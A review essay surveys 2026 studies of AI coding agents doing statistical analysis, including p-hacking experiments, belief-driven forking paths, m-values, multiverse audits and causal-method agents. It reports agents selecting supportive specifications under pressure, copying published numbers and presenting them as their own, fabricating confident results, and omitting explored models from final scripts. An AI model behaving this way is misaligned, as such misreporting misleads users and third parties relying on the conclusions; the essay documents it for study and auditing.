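Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, tested whether agents would keep trying analyses until one gave the result the user wanted, then report that one. They took four published political science studies with null or near-null results and wrote eight prompts, combining two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure for a significant finding. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex each analysed each study's data ten times under every prompt, for 640 sessions in total.

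According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts, even when the user openly asked for significance. They refused to manufacture it on the grounds that doing so was scientific misconduct. Some requests got around this refusal, and the agents then searched systematically through specifications.

The estimates were inflated more in research designs that gave the analyst more choices. For example, an analyst with ten optional background variables has 1,024 possible sets of controls. In a large randomised experiment, the two groups are alike on all ten, so every set gives nearly the same estimate. In a study that relies on covariate adjustment, the estimates can differ widely, and an agent that looks for a large one will probably find one.

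All four studies had found little or no effect, so this experiment shows how agents respond to pressure to inflate a result, but not whether they would play down a real effect.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

An agent can also give users the conclusion they want without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed survey data from many countries and stated whether the data supported the hypothesis. Each agent completed 20 runs for each version of the prompt.

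One version told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. This hardly changed the results. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. Human researchers may be more affected by their beliefs. Among 48 research teams that had analysed the same data, those with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

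Another version explicitly told the agent to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis:

| | Default prompt | Told to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates that were significantly negative | 23.4% | 24.7% |
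| Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts could change this much because it always had supportive estimates to choose from. It produced about 53 estimates per run under the default prompt, of which roughly ten were significantly negative. A report built around those ten would look convincing, and each number in it would be correct for its specification.

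Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in interpretation, not estimation. This is broadly right for Claude Code, but their claim that the instruction didn't steer Codex's choices at all is too strong. They base it on a fall in the share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive, from 15.8% to 5.0%. But the hypothesis predicts a negative effect, so this fall is in the requested direction. Both the fall and the small rise in Claude Code's negative estimates are within the margin of error, so 20 runs per agent can't rule out a modest effect on estimation.

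Claude Code's methods also changed. The share of its models that used ordinary linear regression fell from 59.9% to 21.6%, and the share with clustered standard errors fell from 35.9% to 19.5%. Clustering accounts for similarities among people in the same country, and leaving it out usually makes results look more precise than they are.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. For example, a rule might count the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Under the default prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had a rule. When it was told to select, 8 did, and at least 10 of the other 12 runs supported the hypothesis.

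However, their figures imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it, compared with none of 11 under the default prompt. A rule therefore gave little protection, perhaps because the agent wrote it after reading what the user wanted. In one run, the agent set aside its planned test, which was not significant, and instead counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction. Codex had no rules under the default prompt and only three when told to select, yet its verdicts barely changed.

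A user who asks for supportive results and gets them has not been deceived. But anyone else who reads the conclusion, such as a minister or a manager, will be misled unless the agent states in the report that it selected the results.

### Reporting a number without an analysis

Sometimes the user gives the agent a specific number to match. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex by giving them the data and code of 54 published papers and asking for 221 results. Ten of these results couldn't be reproduced because necessary data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Each agent tried every task three times.

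| Materials and request | Claude Code: correct on the ten impossible tasks | Codex: correct on the ten impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| With the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and a request to select results that match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents made errors after being asked to match the paper's results, they copied numbers from the paper and presented them as their own. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the request for both agents, but for Claude Code they compare the score after the request with the 100% it scored without the paper. Access to the paper alone had already lowered that score to 63.3%, and the request did not lower it further. For Codex, the request seems to have mattered, although the difference is only nine of 30 answers.

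A user could cause the same problem without intending to. Someone who uploads last year's evaluation and asks the agent to confirm its 10-point effect has supplied a number that the agent can return without any analysis. On the whole benchmark, asking the agents to match a target slightly improved Claude Code's accuracy and raised Codex's from 62.1% to 74.1%, largely because Codex gave up less often. Naming a target does help when the data are complete, so users may think it helps in general.

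### Harsh criticism and false certainty

Balani and Panda studied only the reporting stage. They gave an unnamed language model a written summary of statistical results and asked what the results showed. The model had no dataset and ran no analysis. The summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect that failed a check for confounding, a null result from a study large enough to detect an effect, and a null result from one that was too small (an underpowered null).

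The instructions asked for a neutral description, an honest assessment, a search for any sign of significance, or the harshest possible criticism. With 30 responses to each combination, there were 480 in all. Another language model compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table gives the share of responses that misrepresented what the results showed:

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Search for significance | Harsh criticism |
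|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, small study | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the model was told to criticise a real effect, it left the numbers unchanged but wrote that the effect might not be trustworthy. Its reasons included the sample size and the suspiciously similar effects across tasks. Some of these points could be fair, and part of the 97% reflects the instruction to look only for weaknesses. But a user who asks for tough criticism to guard against wishful thinking may dismiss a sound result.

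The 100% is more surprising, because the model did not give the user the positive finding the prompt asked for. In most of these responses, it declined to claim an effect and noted that the study was small, but then described the result as a clean or credible null, which the small study could not support. The 95% confidence interval for one of its main measures ran from −0.171 to 0.024, compared with −0.006 to 0.004 in the large study. The large study therefore rules out all but tiny changes, while the small one is consistent with a fall almost as large as the 0.192 rise in the summary with a real effect. If an agent made this mistake about support calls, a company might drop them after a trial that was too small to show whether they worked.

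Balani and Panda say misrepresentation was concentrated in two combinations, but their figures also show a 70% rate for a third, harsh criticism of the small study. Asking for honesty didn't clearly help with that study either. The model misrepresented it in 4 of 30 responses when asked to be honest, compared with 1 of 30 under the neutral instruction.

The zeros for confounded results are less reassuring than they look, because the summary already stated that the effect had failed its check in every group of tasks, and the model only had to repeat this. In the job-training file, nothing marks the licence as a confounder, so an agent under pressure to find an effect would have to notice the problem itself.

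Tone changed more often than content. Harsh criticism changed the tone of 83–100% of responses, depending on the kind of result. The rate for confounded results was 83%, although Balani and Panda write that a confound blocks tone changes almost entirely. The exact rates are doubtful because the judging model's labels were inconsistent. A "tone-only change" was supposed to mean that the conclusion stayed correct, but for harsh criticism of a real effect, the judge labeled all 30 responses as tone-only changes and 29 of them as factually wrong.

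### Can the estimate change too?

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found that the result a user hopes for can also affect the estimate a model reports. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. The mergers gradually raised prices by 8%, 10% and 7% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. Fourteen models, which could run code, received the same data with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not.

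The most accurate models tended to shift their estimates most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller average effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. When the user wanted to show a rise, the better models generally reported larger effects. Allen and Peterson found the same pattern when they relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue. They suggest that a model that can analyse the data in more ways and better predict what the user wants may also be easier to influence.

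These shifts don't necessarily mean that the models changed their calculations. If a response concluded that there was no effect, Allen and Peterson recorded the estimate as 0, even if the code had produced a small positive number. Their measure therefore mixes changes in the calculated estimate with changes in the stated conclusion. But the request did change the models' methods in some cases, so changed conclusions probably don't explain all of the shifts.

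They also say that the three requests ask for the same estimand, but the question doesn't specify one. By the end of the period, prices had risen by an average of 4.17% across all departments and by about 8.3% in the three affected departments. A standard regression that averages over all departments and the whole period after the merger gives only 1.8%, because prices took months to rise. A model biased toward the result the user hopes for could report 1.8% or 8.3% without any arithmetic error.

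The finding that better models are easier to influence also needs some caution, because Allen and Peterson measure influence as the proportional fall in each department's estimated effect, averaged over the six departments. A fall from 0.2% to 0 in a department with no true effect counts as much as a fall from 8% to 0 in one with a real effect. Accurate models are more likely to have estimates near 0 in the unaffected departments, so this measure could exaggerate how much they were influenced. The overall averages show a similar pattern, so the finding is unlikely to be only an artefact of the measure.

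Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, give a small demonstration with US health survey data. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no link. Both agents had to make defensible choices, and each found the result it was told to find. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported a change of +0.0005 per single unit, with an interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060.

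The results look contradictory partly because the agents used different units. Per 10 units, the second agent's estimate is +0.005, and its interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise and did not show that there was no link. There was only one run per request and no run with a neutral request, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

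### Which stage gives way?

A user's hopes most clearly affect what the agent chooses to report and conclude. Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its estimates hardly changed, and both agents sometimes reported published numbers they had not reproduced. Wording probably changes more often, but a stricter tone does less harm than a wrong conclusion. Open pressure mostly did not change the estimates in Asher and colleagues' experiment, but Allen and Peterson's results suggest that estimates can shift when the data allow several reasonable answers.

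Rerunning the agent's code would therefore miss much of the problem, because it would produce the same selected number. A reviewer also needs the estimates that the agent left out. As another check, Allen and Peterson recommend asking for the same analysis with a neutral request, a request to confirm the hypothesis and a request to refute it. If the organiser gets 24, 24 and 0, the request has influenced the answer. Even if all three answers match, the estimate could be wrong because the analyses could share a false assumption.

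## How much does the answer depend on choices the user never sees?

Agents also make choices that nobody asked them to make, such as whether to measure churn over 30 days or 90. Methodologists call a choice with two or more defensible options a fork. A specification is a complete set of choices, from the sample to the standard errors, and the user normally sees the result of only one specification.

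### Four versions of one estimate

In Ashton's main example of invisible forking (rerunning an analysis without keeping a record), a health insurer starts requiring approval for medical scans and wants to know whether this reduced unnecessary ones. An analyst tries four specifications with an AI assistant:

| Specification | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy against after it | 3% | Not significant |
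| Also adjusting for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| Also leaving out emergency scans | 7% | 0.03 |
| Also leaving out members who were not enrolled throughout | 9% | 0.01 |

The team reports the 9% and describes the exclusions as improvements, which the analyst sincerely believes they are.

If the policy had no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold would still give a false positive 5% of the time. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. But the insurer's tests use mostly the same members and scans, so they are not independent. If the number of scans happens to be low after the policy starts, all four estimates will tend to show a reduction. Four tests that always agreed would give a false positive only 5% of the time, so the real figure lies between 5% and 18.5%. This range assumes that the analyst would have stopped at four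 tests, but they might well have run a fifth if the fourth result had been disappointing.

Some of these steps are easier to justify than others. Emergency scans never needed approval, so excluding them makes sense whatever the result, and the analyst could have decided to do so beforehand. In Ashton's second example, one of the steps is a mistake. A subscription company offers an annual plan to randomly chosen users and finds that it cuts the cost of winning a customer by 4.2% (p = 0.12). The analyst then keeps only the users who became paying customers. The offer may have affected who paid, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable. After two more changes, the reduction is 10.3% with p = 0.001. A list of all four specifications would reveal the search, but a reader would still need causal reasoning to see that the first exclusion is an error rather than one of several reasonable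 choices.

Ashton argues that AI makes invisible forking worse because a new specification takes seconds, the assistant does not remember or mention earlier ones, and a conversation makes each attempt feel like a refinement. The second reason is weaker for agents, which can usually see earlier results from their session, though they don't have to report them.

### Same data, different agents

Agents can disagree even when given identical instructions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the trading records of a large US share fund from 2015 to 2024 and asked how six features of the market had changed per year. These questions are about trends rather than causes, but choices in the analysis affect the answers in the same way.

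One question was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right because share prices also changed. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers. Every estimate was statistically significant, so a user who received one would have had no sign that the other measure gave the opposite result.

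The answer a user got depended partly on the model. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one kind of measure, and all the agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Still, agreement among many agents may only reflect tendencies they share.

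Agents still disagree when the prompt states exactly which quantity to estimate. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran four models 4,946 times on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each prompt specified the quantity. On a question about television news and political views, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed an AI audit. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods, standard errors and ways of combining election years.

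More detailed instructions help. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team that had studied the referees, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate. They tested only one specification, and an ordinary user could rarely write one that detailed.

### Opposite beliefs, opposite results

Bertran and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt told the agent to maximise the evidence than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Most of that gap reflects the explicit instruction to maximise the evidence, since calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

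Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs could matter much more. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents a paragraph stating one belief and another 20 a paragraph stating the opposing belief, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its result.

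On all four questions, the reported results differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, a disagreement of 2.8 percentage points about how much support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The gap between the agents was 0.020, or 72% as large. This percentage is approximate because it is based on two small groups and one question.

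The agents' gap was about nine times the human gap when measured in Z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error). A reader who saw one agent's report would therefore often have found the evidence strong.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes. The agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.008, which is 40% of the gap in the real data. Since there was no effect to find, this difference must have come from the choice of analysis.

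The agents' records show that their results diverged in two ways. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same estimates in the first round, but tried increasingly different models over the next nine. Each agent then tended to report a model that suited its belief better than its average model from the last round. Miao and colleagues call the first process exploration and the second selection. For example, if two groups' average estimates differ by 0 in round 1 and by 4 in round 10, and their reported results differ by 7, exploration contributes 4 and selection contributes 3. In the study, both contributed substantially on all four questions.

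One pair of agents got almost identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated the estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent objected that differences between countries could explain the estimates, and planned to adjust for those differences. The objection was sound, and the anti-immigration agent had just as much reason to raise it.

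The choice of immigration measure also mattered. Models using the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while models using recent migration more often gave positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used recent migration more. The two measures are different treatments, so the agents disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. But a gap remained when Miao and colleagues told every agent which measures to use.

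Besides stating a belief, the prompts instructed each agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and trust its own judgement about which findings were most important, and every round began with a reminder of that perspective. The agents also had to fit 100 models and pick one. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment on the same topic, a similar anti-immigration persona hardly changed the average estimate, but that average covered all of an agent's estimates. A user who mentions a belief once will probably influence the agent less than these prompts did, unless the agent tries many models and reports a single result.

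### What reviewers can see

Most of the analyses behind these opposite results passed review. Miao and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.4, whether each of the 160 reported analyses had an error serious enough that readers shouldn't trust the estimate. It passed 137 (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

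Miao and colleagues' conclusion that the opposing results came from sound analyses is too strong, because the human reviewers hardly agreed with one another. On average, a reviewer passed 69% of the analyses. If three reviewers had each passed 69% at random, a majority would have passed 77% of the analyses, which is almost exactly the observed share. The agreement score in the paper implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict roughly 60% of the time, compared with 57% for random verdicts. The AI review matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, and random verdicts with similar pass rates would match on about 25 to 28. The high pass rates therefore show only that the reviewers found no flaw they could agree on.

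The task also prevented reviewers from penalising some errors. They saw a summary of the chosen specification but not of the other 99. They were instructed not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the data would share, so an unmeasured confounder could bias every estimate without causing any analysis to fail.

Reviewers who see the whole session can catch more. In Bertran and colleagues' study, an AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 34% of them. It rejected 21–23% of runs in which the agent was given neutral instructions or just a belief, but 53–57% of those in which the agent was told to search for support. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the models tested. Among runs with neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of Sonnet's and 19–29% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have been lenient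 towards analyses like its own.

Feedback did not bring the agents' estimates closer together either. Gao and Xiao gave each agent two written AI reviews after it had finished and asked it to revise its work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, more estimates moved away from the median (36%) than towards it (28%).

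The agents then read the five top-rated reports and revised their work again. This time, the spread among agents using the same type of measure fell by 80–99% where they converged. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used one type of measure switched to the type in the top reports, but good arguments in those reports could also explain that. The trading-volume results are better evidence of imitation, because 87% of agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A good reason to prefer one measure should have moved agents in one direction. Showing some agents randomly chosen reports would have been a clearer test.

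When a team of agents reaches a consensus, it may therefore hide a point where the analysis could have gone another way. In early trials, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some agents found and copied others' files.

### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, that places a reported result among the results other analyses would have given. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance would produce such an extreme result in other samples. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often other analyses would produce one. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set, then

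$$m(t_0) = 2\min\big\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\big\}$$

For example, suppose an agent reports that a training course raises employment by 24 points, and 20 of 1,000 other analyses of the same data give 24 or more. The smaller tail is 0.02, so m = 0.04. The formula doubles the tail, as a two-sided p-value does, because an unusually low result would have been just as notable.

To build the reference set, Miao and colleagues ran agents with positive, negative and neutral instructions, collected every statistical model the agents fitted, and removed those that failed AI review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of more than 6,000 models and cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval, so the average interval reflected much less than half of the uncertainty on this question.

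They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams' analyses had been typical of the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% of all the analyses did, and 40% of those with statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

Other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. If those models tend to give different results, the results would look extreme even if nobody had selected them. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the low values.

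The m-value depends heavily on which agents supply the reference set. Suppose that half of the 1,000 analyses in the example came from agents told that the course works and half from agents told that it doesn't, and that all 20 of the high estimates came from the first half. The same reported analysis then has an m-value of 2 × 20/500 = 0.08 if only the first half is the reference set, and 0 if only the second half is. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that a small m-value does not show whether a result is strong evidence against its own null hypothesis. It proposes resampling the data under the null hypothesis instead, which requires knowing whether the agent switched to another analysis but not every analysis it could have chosen.

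Miao and colleagues acknowledged this dependence and rebuilt the reference set with Codex. The old and new sets gave the same classification, above or below 0.05, in 93% of cases. This is reassuring about those two agents, although both sets used the same kinds of instructions. The reported rank correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both m-values for each result come from the same reported Z-statistic. Two reference sets with similar centres will therefore rank the results similarly even if one is much wider.

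The reference set is supposed to contain only analyses without major errors, but the AI review that filtered it matched expert judgement little better than chance. If flawed analyses with extreme results remain in the set, an extreme report will look more ordinary than it should.

When most agents make the same error, a correct result can have a low m-value and a wrong one a high m-value. In the earlier example of a course that started at different times in two regions, the traditional regression gave −0.5 although every true effect was positive. If 990 of 1,000 agents ran that regression and 10 used a newer method that gave the correct first effect of 1, the correct answer would have an m-value of 0.02, while the wrong one would look typical.

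### Ten published papers

Agents can also work through the possible analysis choices systematically, which is called multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published papers. One agent first reproduces the main result. A second lists alternative choices, and a third rates each as valid, questionable or invalid and decides how to test significance before anyone has seen the alternative estimates. Another agent then runs the remaining combinations, and a separate one checks its code.

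They applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates. All ten main results could be reproduced, but they differed widely in how well they held up. Six of them were:

| Paper | Specifications | Same sign as published | Same sign and significant | A choice or check that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Adjusting for variables measured after treatment |
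| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The level at which standard errors are clustered |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparing with units already treated |
| F (main result) | 96 | 100% | 67% | The functional form |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | A significance test based on the random assignment |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | A check for effects before the treatment |

Paper E has the same problem as the two-region example. Its published estimate came entirely from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment, and comparisons that excluded those units gave an effect in the opposite direction. In Paper A, every specification gave a positive effect, but the typical estimate without controls measured after the treatment was about half the published one.

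Readers could not have learned much of this from the published papers, which said little or nothing about many of the most important choices. Five of the ten papers explicitly claimed that a result was robust or had passed a check, but the data did not support the claim. For example, one paper stated that clustering standard errors at a higher level did not change the results, but when Gao and Xiao's agents tried it, every main specification lost significance.

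The share of specifications that support a result doesn't measure how likely the result is to be true. Every specification counts equally, so adding close variants of one analysis changes the share. A small sample can make most specifications insignificant even if the effect is real. In Paper J, by contrast, 47% of the specifications supported the published conclusion, but all but one of those 91 specifications also found an apparent effect before the treatment had happened. This suggests they measured something other than the effect of the treatment.

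The auditing agents also make choices that affect the result. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict as the original audit on six of the ten papers. For Paper H, it chose a different significance test, and the share of supporting specifications rose from 0% to 38%. For another paper, it never considered adjusting for a trend that the original audit had included in every specification, and the share was 46% instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of choices from several models, which would help when one model misses a choice but not when models disagree about the right test.

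The audits also had silent errors. Code reviews found five problems serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the output would have looked plausible. The system caught this error because a different agent checked the code.

These audits cost a median of $56 per paper, so many users can now afford similar ones. The ten papers were not a random sample, so they do not show how often published results are fragile. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) extends the approach to 324 papers. Its agents must fix the list of specifications before estimating any alternative, and the agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to compare outcomes with the treatment.

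### Choices that are not on the checklist

A multiverse analysis can only vary the choices somebody has thought of. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) tries to find choices without a predefined list. Its tool uses language models to extract each decision from an analyst's code and report, then groups decisions that answer the same question. The researchers applied it to 204 agent analyses from Bertran and colleagues' referee data and 19 analyses by human teams.

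The tool found 317 decision points, most of which only a few analyses reached. Bertran and colleagues had compared the same agents using a fixed list of choices. Balaji and colleagues found nearly everything on that list, but 60% of the most common decision points they found were not on it. A user who asks an agent to vary the controls, the sample and the standard errors may therefore miss choices that most analyses involve.

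Seventeen forks were both common and contested, including how to calculate standard errors, what to do with players whose skin tone had no rating, and which rule decides whether the data support the hypothesis. The choice of how to calculate standard errors was most closely associated with the final verdict. Together, 36 forks predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts in data not used to fit the prediction. These results are associations, since nobody assigned the choices at random.

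Even a careful reader of the reports would have missed some of the choices. About 64% of the decisions in the agents' code could be recovered from their reports alone, compared with 53% for the human teams. By another measure, the reports left out less, with about 7–9% of decisions in the code having no matching statement in the report. The two measures probably differ because a vague sentence can match a decision without giving enough detail to identify it.

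The exact numbers depend on the tool used to read the analyses. Switching to a different model roughly doubled the measured share of unstated decisions, and repeated runs on identical input found about 281 to 317 forks. Common forks were much more stable than rare ones. Balaji and colleagues studied only one question, so the 60% may not apply to others.

### Does a log make agents easier to audit?

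Miao and colleagues argue that agents make it easier to search through analyses but also easier to audit that search, because software can record every model. Ashton writes that AI prompting leaves no auditable record by default. Both can be right, because Miao and colleagues instructed their agents to save the code and results of every round. They also told each agent to write a final script with only the chosen model and no comments, so a user who received only that script would know nothing about the other 99 models.

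When someone keeps the records, an agent's analysis is easier to check than a person's. Of the 31 human teams whose materials Balaji and colleagues collected, only 19 had shared a script that the tool could use. Each of the 207 agent runs came with a script, a report (one of them empty) and a trace of the agent's reasoning. Records also help expose fabricated results. In early tests, Bertran and colleagues found confident reports of results that the agent had made up. Their auditor could check these reports against the code's output.

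A log can still be incomplete because it covers only one session, and a user can run ten and keep the best. Balaji and colleagues found agents that had searched through specifications outside the code they delivered, so the final script would not have revealed the search. Rerunning other agents, as the m-value requires, shows which analyses an analyst could have tried, but not which ones this agent did try. The log may also contain a convincing reason that the agent would not have given if the result had been different, as with the pro-immigration agent's objection to its first estimates.

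Somebody also has to read the logs. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 mapping the choices in 223 analyses, or about $3.60 per analysis. One of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models for about $1.68. The projects differ, but they suggest that checking analyses can cost more than producing them.

For the insurer, a full log would be short and useful. A manager could see the estimates of 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% in order and ask which exclusions the analyst would have made regardless of the result. But as Ashton describes them, none of the four specifications compares the insurer's members with people the policy did not cover. If scans were becoming less common everywhere that year, all four estimates would be wrong, and the log would not show it.

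## Do agents built for causal inference choose sound methods?

A specialist in causal inference would probably have asked the insurer's analyst for a comparison group before estimating anything. Several research groups have tried to give agents this kind of knowledge by writing down rules for choosing a method, so that the agents rely less on a language model's judgement.

### From the question to a method

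Causal AI Scientist (CAIS) is an agent that answers a causal question about a dataset without asking the user to pick a method. Its code repository, causalNLP's *Causal AI Scientist*, describes these steps:

1. A language model reads the question, a description of the data and the columns. It names the treatment, the outcome and the covariates, and looks for a possible instrument or cutoff.
2. A decision tree with fixed rules uses these facts to select a method.
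3. The software runs statistical checks on the method's assumptions. If a check fails, it goes back to the tree and picks another method.
4. A prewritten code template computes the estimate, and a language model explains it in words, with its assumptions and limitations.

The software's documentation calls it Causal Agent. The flowchart in Causal Agent's *Method Selection Decision Tree* first separates randomised experiments from other data. For an experiment, it selects an instrumental-variable analysis if there is an instrument, regression if there are covariates but no instrument, and otherwise a difference in means. For other data, it selects difference-in-differences if there is a time structure, regression discontinuity if there is a cutoff, and an instrumental-variable analysis if there is an instrument. If the data have none of these but many covariates, it selects matching when the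 groups overlap well and weighting when they don't. The last resort is regression with whatever controls are available.

### "Do calls reduce churn?"

Suppose a user gives CAIS the support-call file, which records who got an offer, who took a call and who left. The answer depends on how the language model labels the columns in step 1:

| Treatment | Instrument | Method from the tree | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
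| Call | Offer | Instrumental variable | −10 |
| Offer | None | Difference in means | −4 |
| Call | None | Difference in means | −15 |

The tree works as intended in all three cases. In the last row, the model correctly identifies a randomised experiment but misses the instrument, so the tree makes the misleading comparison between customers who took a call and those who did not. With fixed rules, much of the risk therefore lies in the labels the model assigns. GPT-5 often made this kind of error in Sawarni and colleagues' test.

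If the model labels everything correctly, CAIS checks whether the offer led enough people to take a call. It uses the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts the treatment. Here F is about 333, far above the threshold of 10, so the analysis goes ahead. In Causal Agent's source code, the decision tree attaches a list of assumptions to each method, but the list for instruments doesn't mention that the estimate covers only compliers. The written explanation may therefore still mislead unless the language model adds this point.

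The code also differs from the flowchart. If the software detects a time structure, it ranks difference-in-differences joint first with instrumental variables, even in a randomised experiment. A company that randomised an offer and recorded the month could get a difference-in-differences analysis instead of a simple comparison. This can work well if the file covers the months before the offer, but it assumes parallel trends, which the simple comparison doesn't.

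More seriously, the tree has no branch for data that are insufficient to answer the question. Suppose the insurer's approval rule applied to every member from the same day. The documentation correctly rules out difference-in-differences here, but it recommends cross-sectional methods, which also need untreated people. A regression on the whole file would compare scans before and after the rule, as the insurer's analyst did at first.

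### Larger libraries and textbooks

In ordinary prediction, an agent could try every method and keep the one that best predicts unseen rows. *Learned Causal Method Prediction* (2023) explains that this does not work for causal methods, because judging them requires knowing the true causal model. For example, adjusting for licences improves the predictions even when it removes the effect of the course.

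*Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing algorithms on simulated data beforehand. Its agent first removes algorithms that don't suit the data, for example because there are too many variables. It ranks the rest using the simulation results and notes on each algorithm's assumptions, then chooses settings for the top-ranked algorithm and runs it. If the code crashes, a language model revises the settings or the algorithm until the code runs.

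Of the 36 tools that Wang and colleagues list in the library, 24 are causal discovery algorithms, which try to recover a causal graph from data. Ten cover effects or counterfactuals, but they don't include difference-in-differences or regression discontinuity. Some of the rules for choosing a method also have little to do with causation. For example, Causal-Copilot picks between two matching methods by checking whether the file has more discrete or more continuous variables.

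Wang and colleagues tested Causal-Copilot on causal discovery, so their results show how well it recovers causal graphs, not how well it estimates effects. They used simulated data and scored the graphs from 0 to 1. In the default setting, with 10 variables and 1,000 rows, Causal-Copilot scored 0.90, slightly below two standard algorithms that scored 0.92. On dense graphs, where many variables affect one another, it scored 0.78, and none of the alternatives scored above 0.45. Choosing an algorithm to suit the data seems to help most when the data are unusual.

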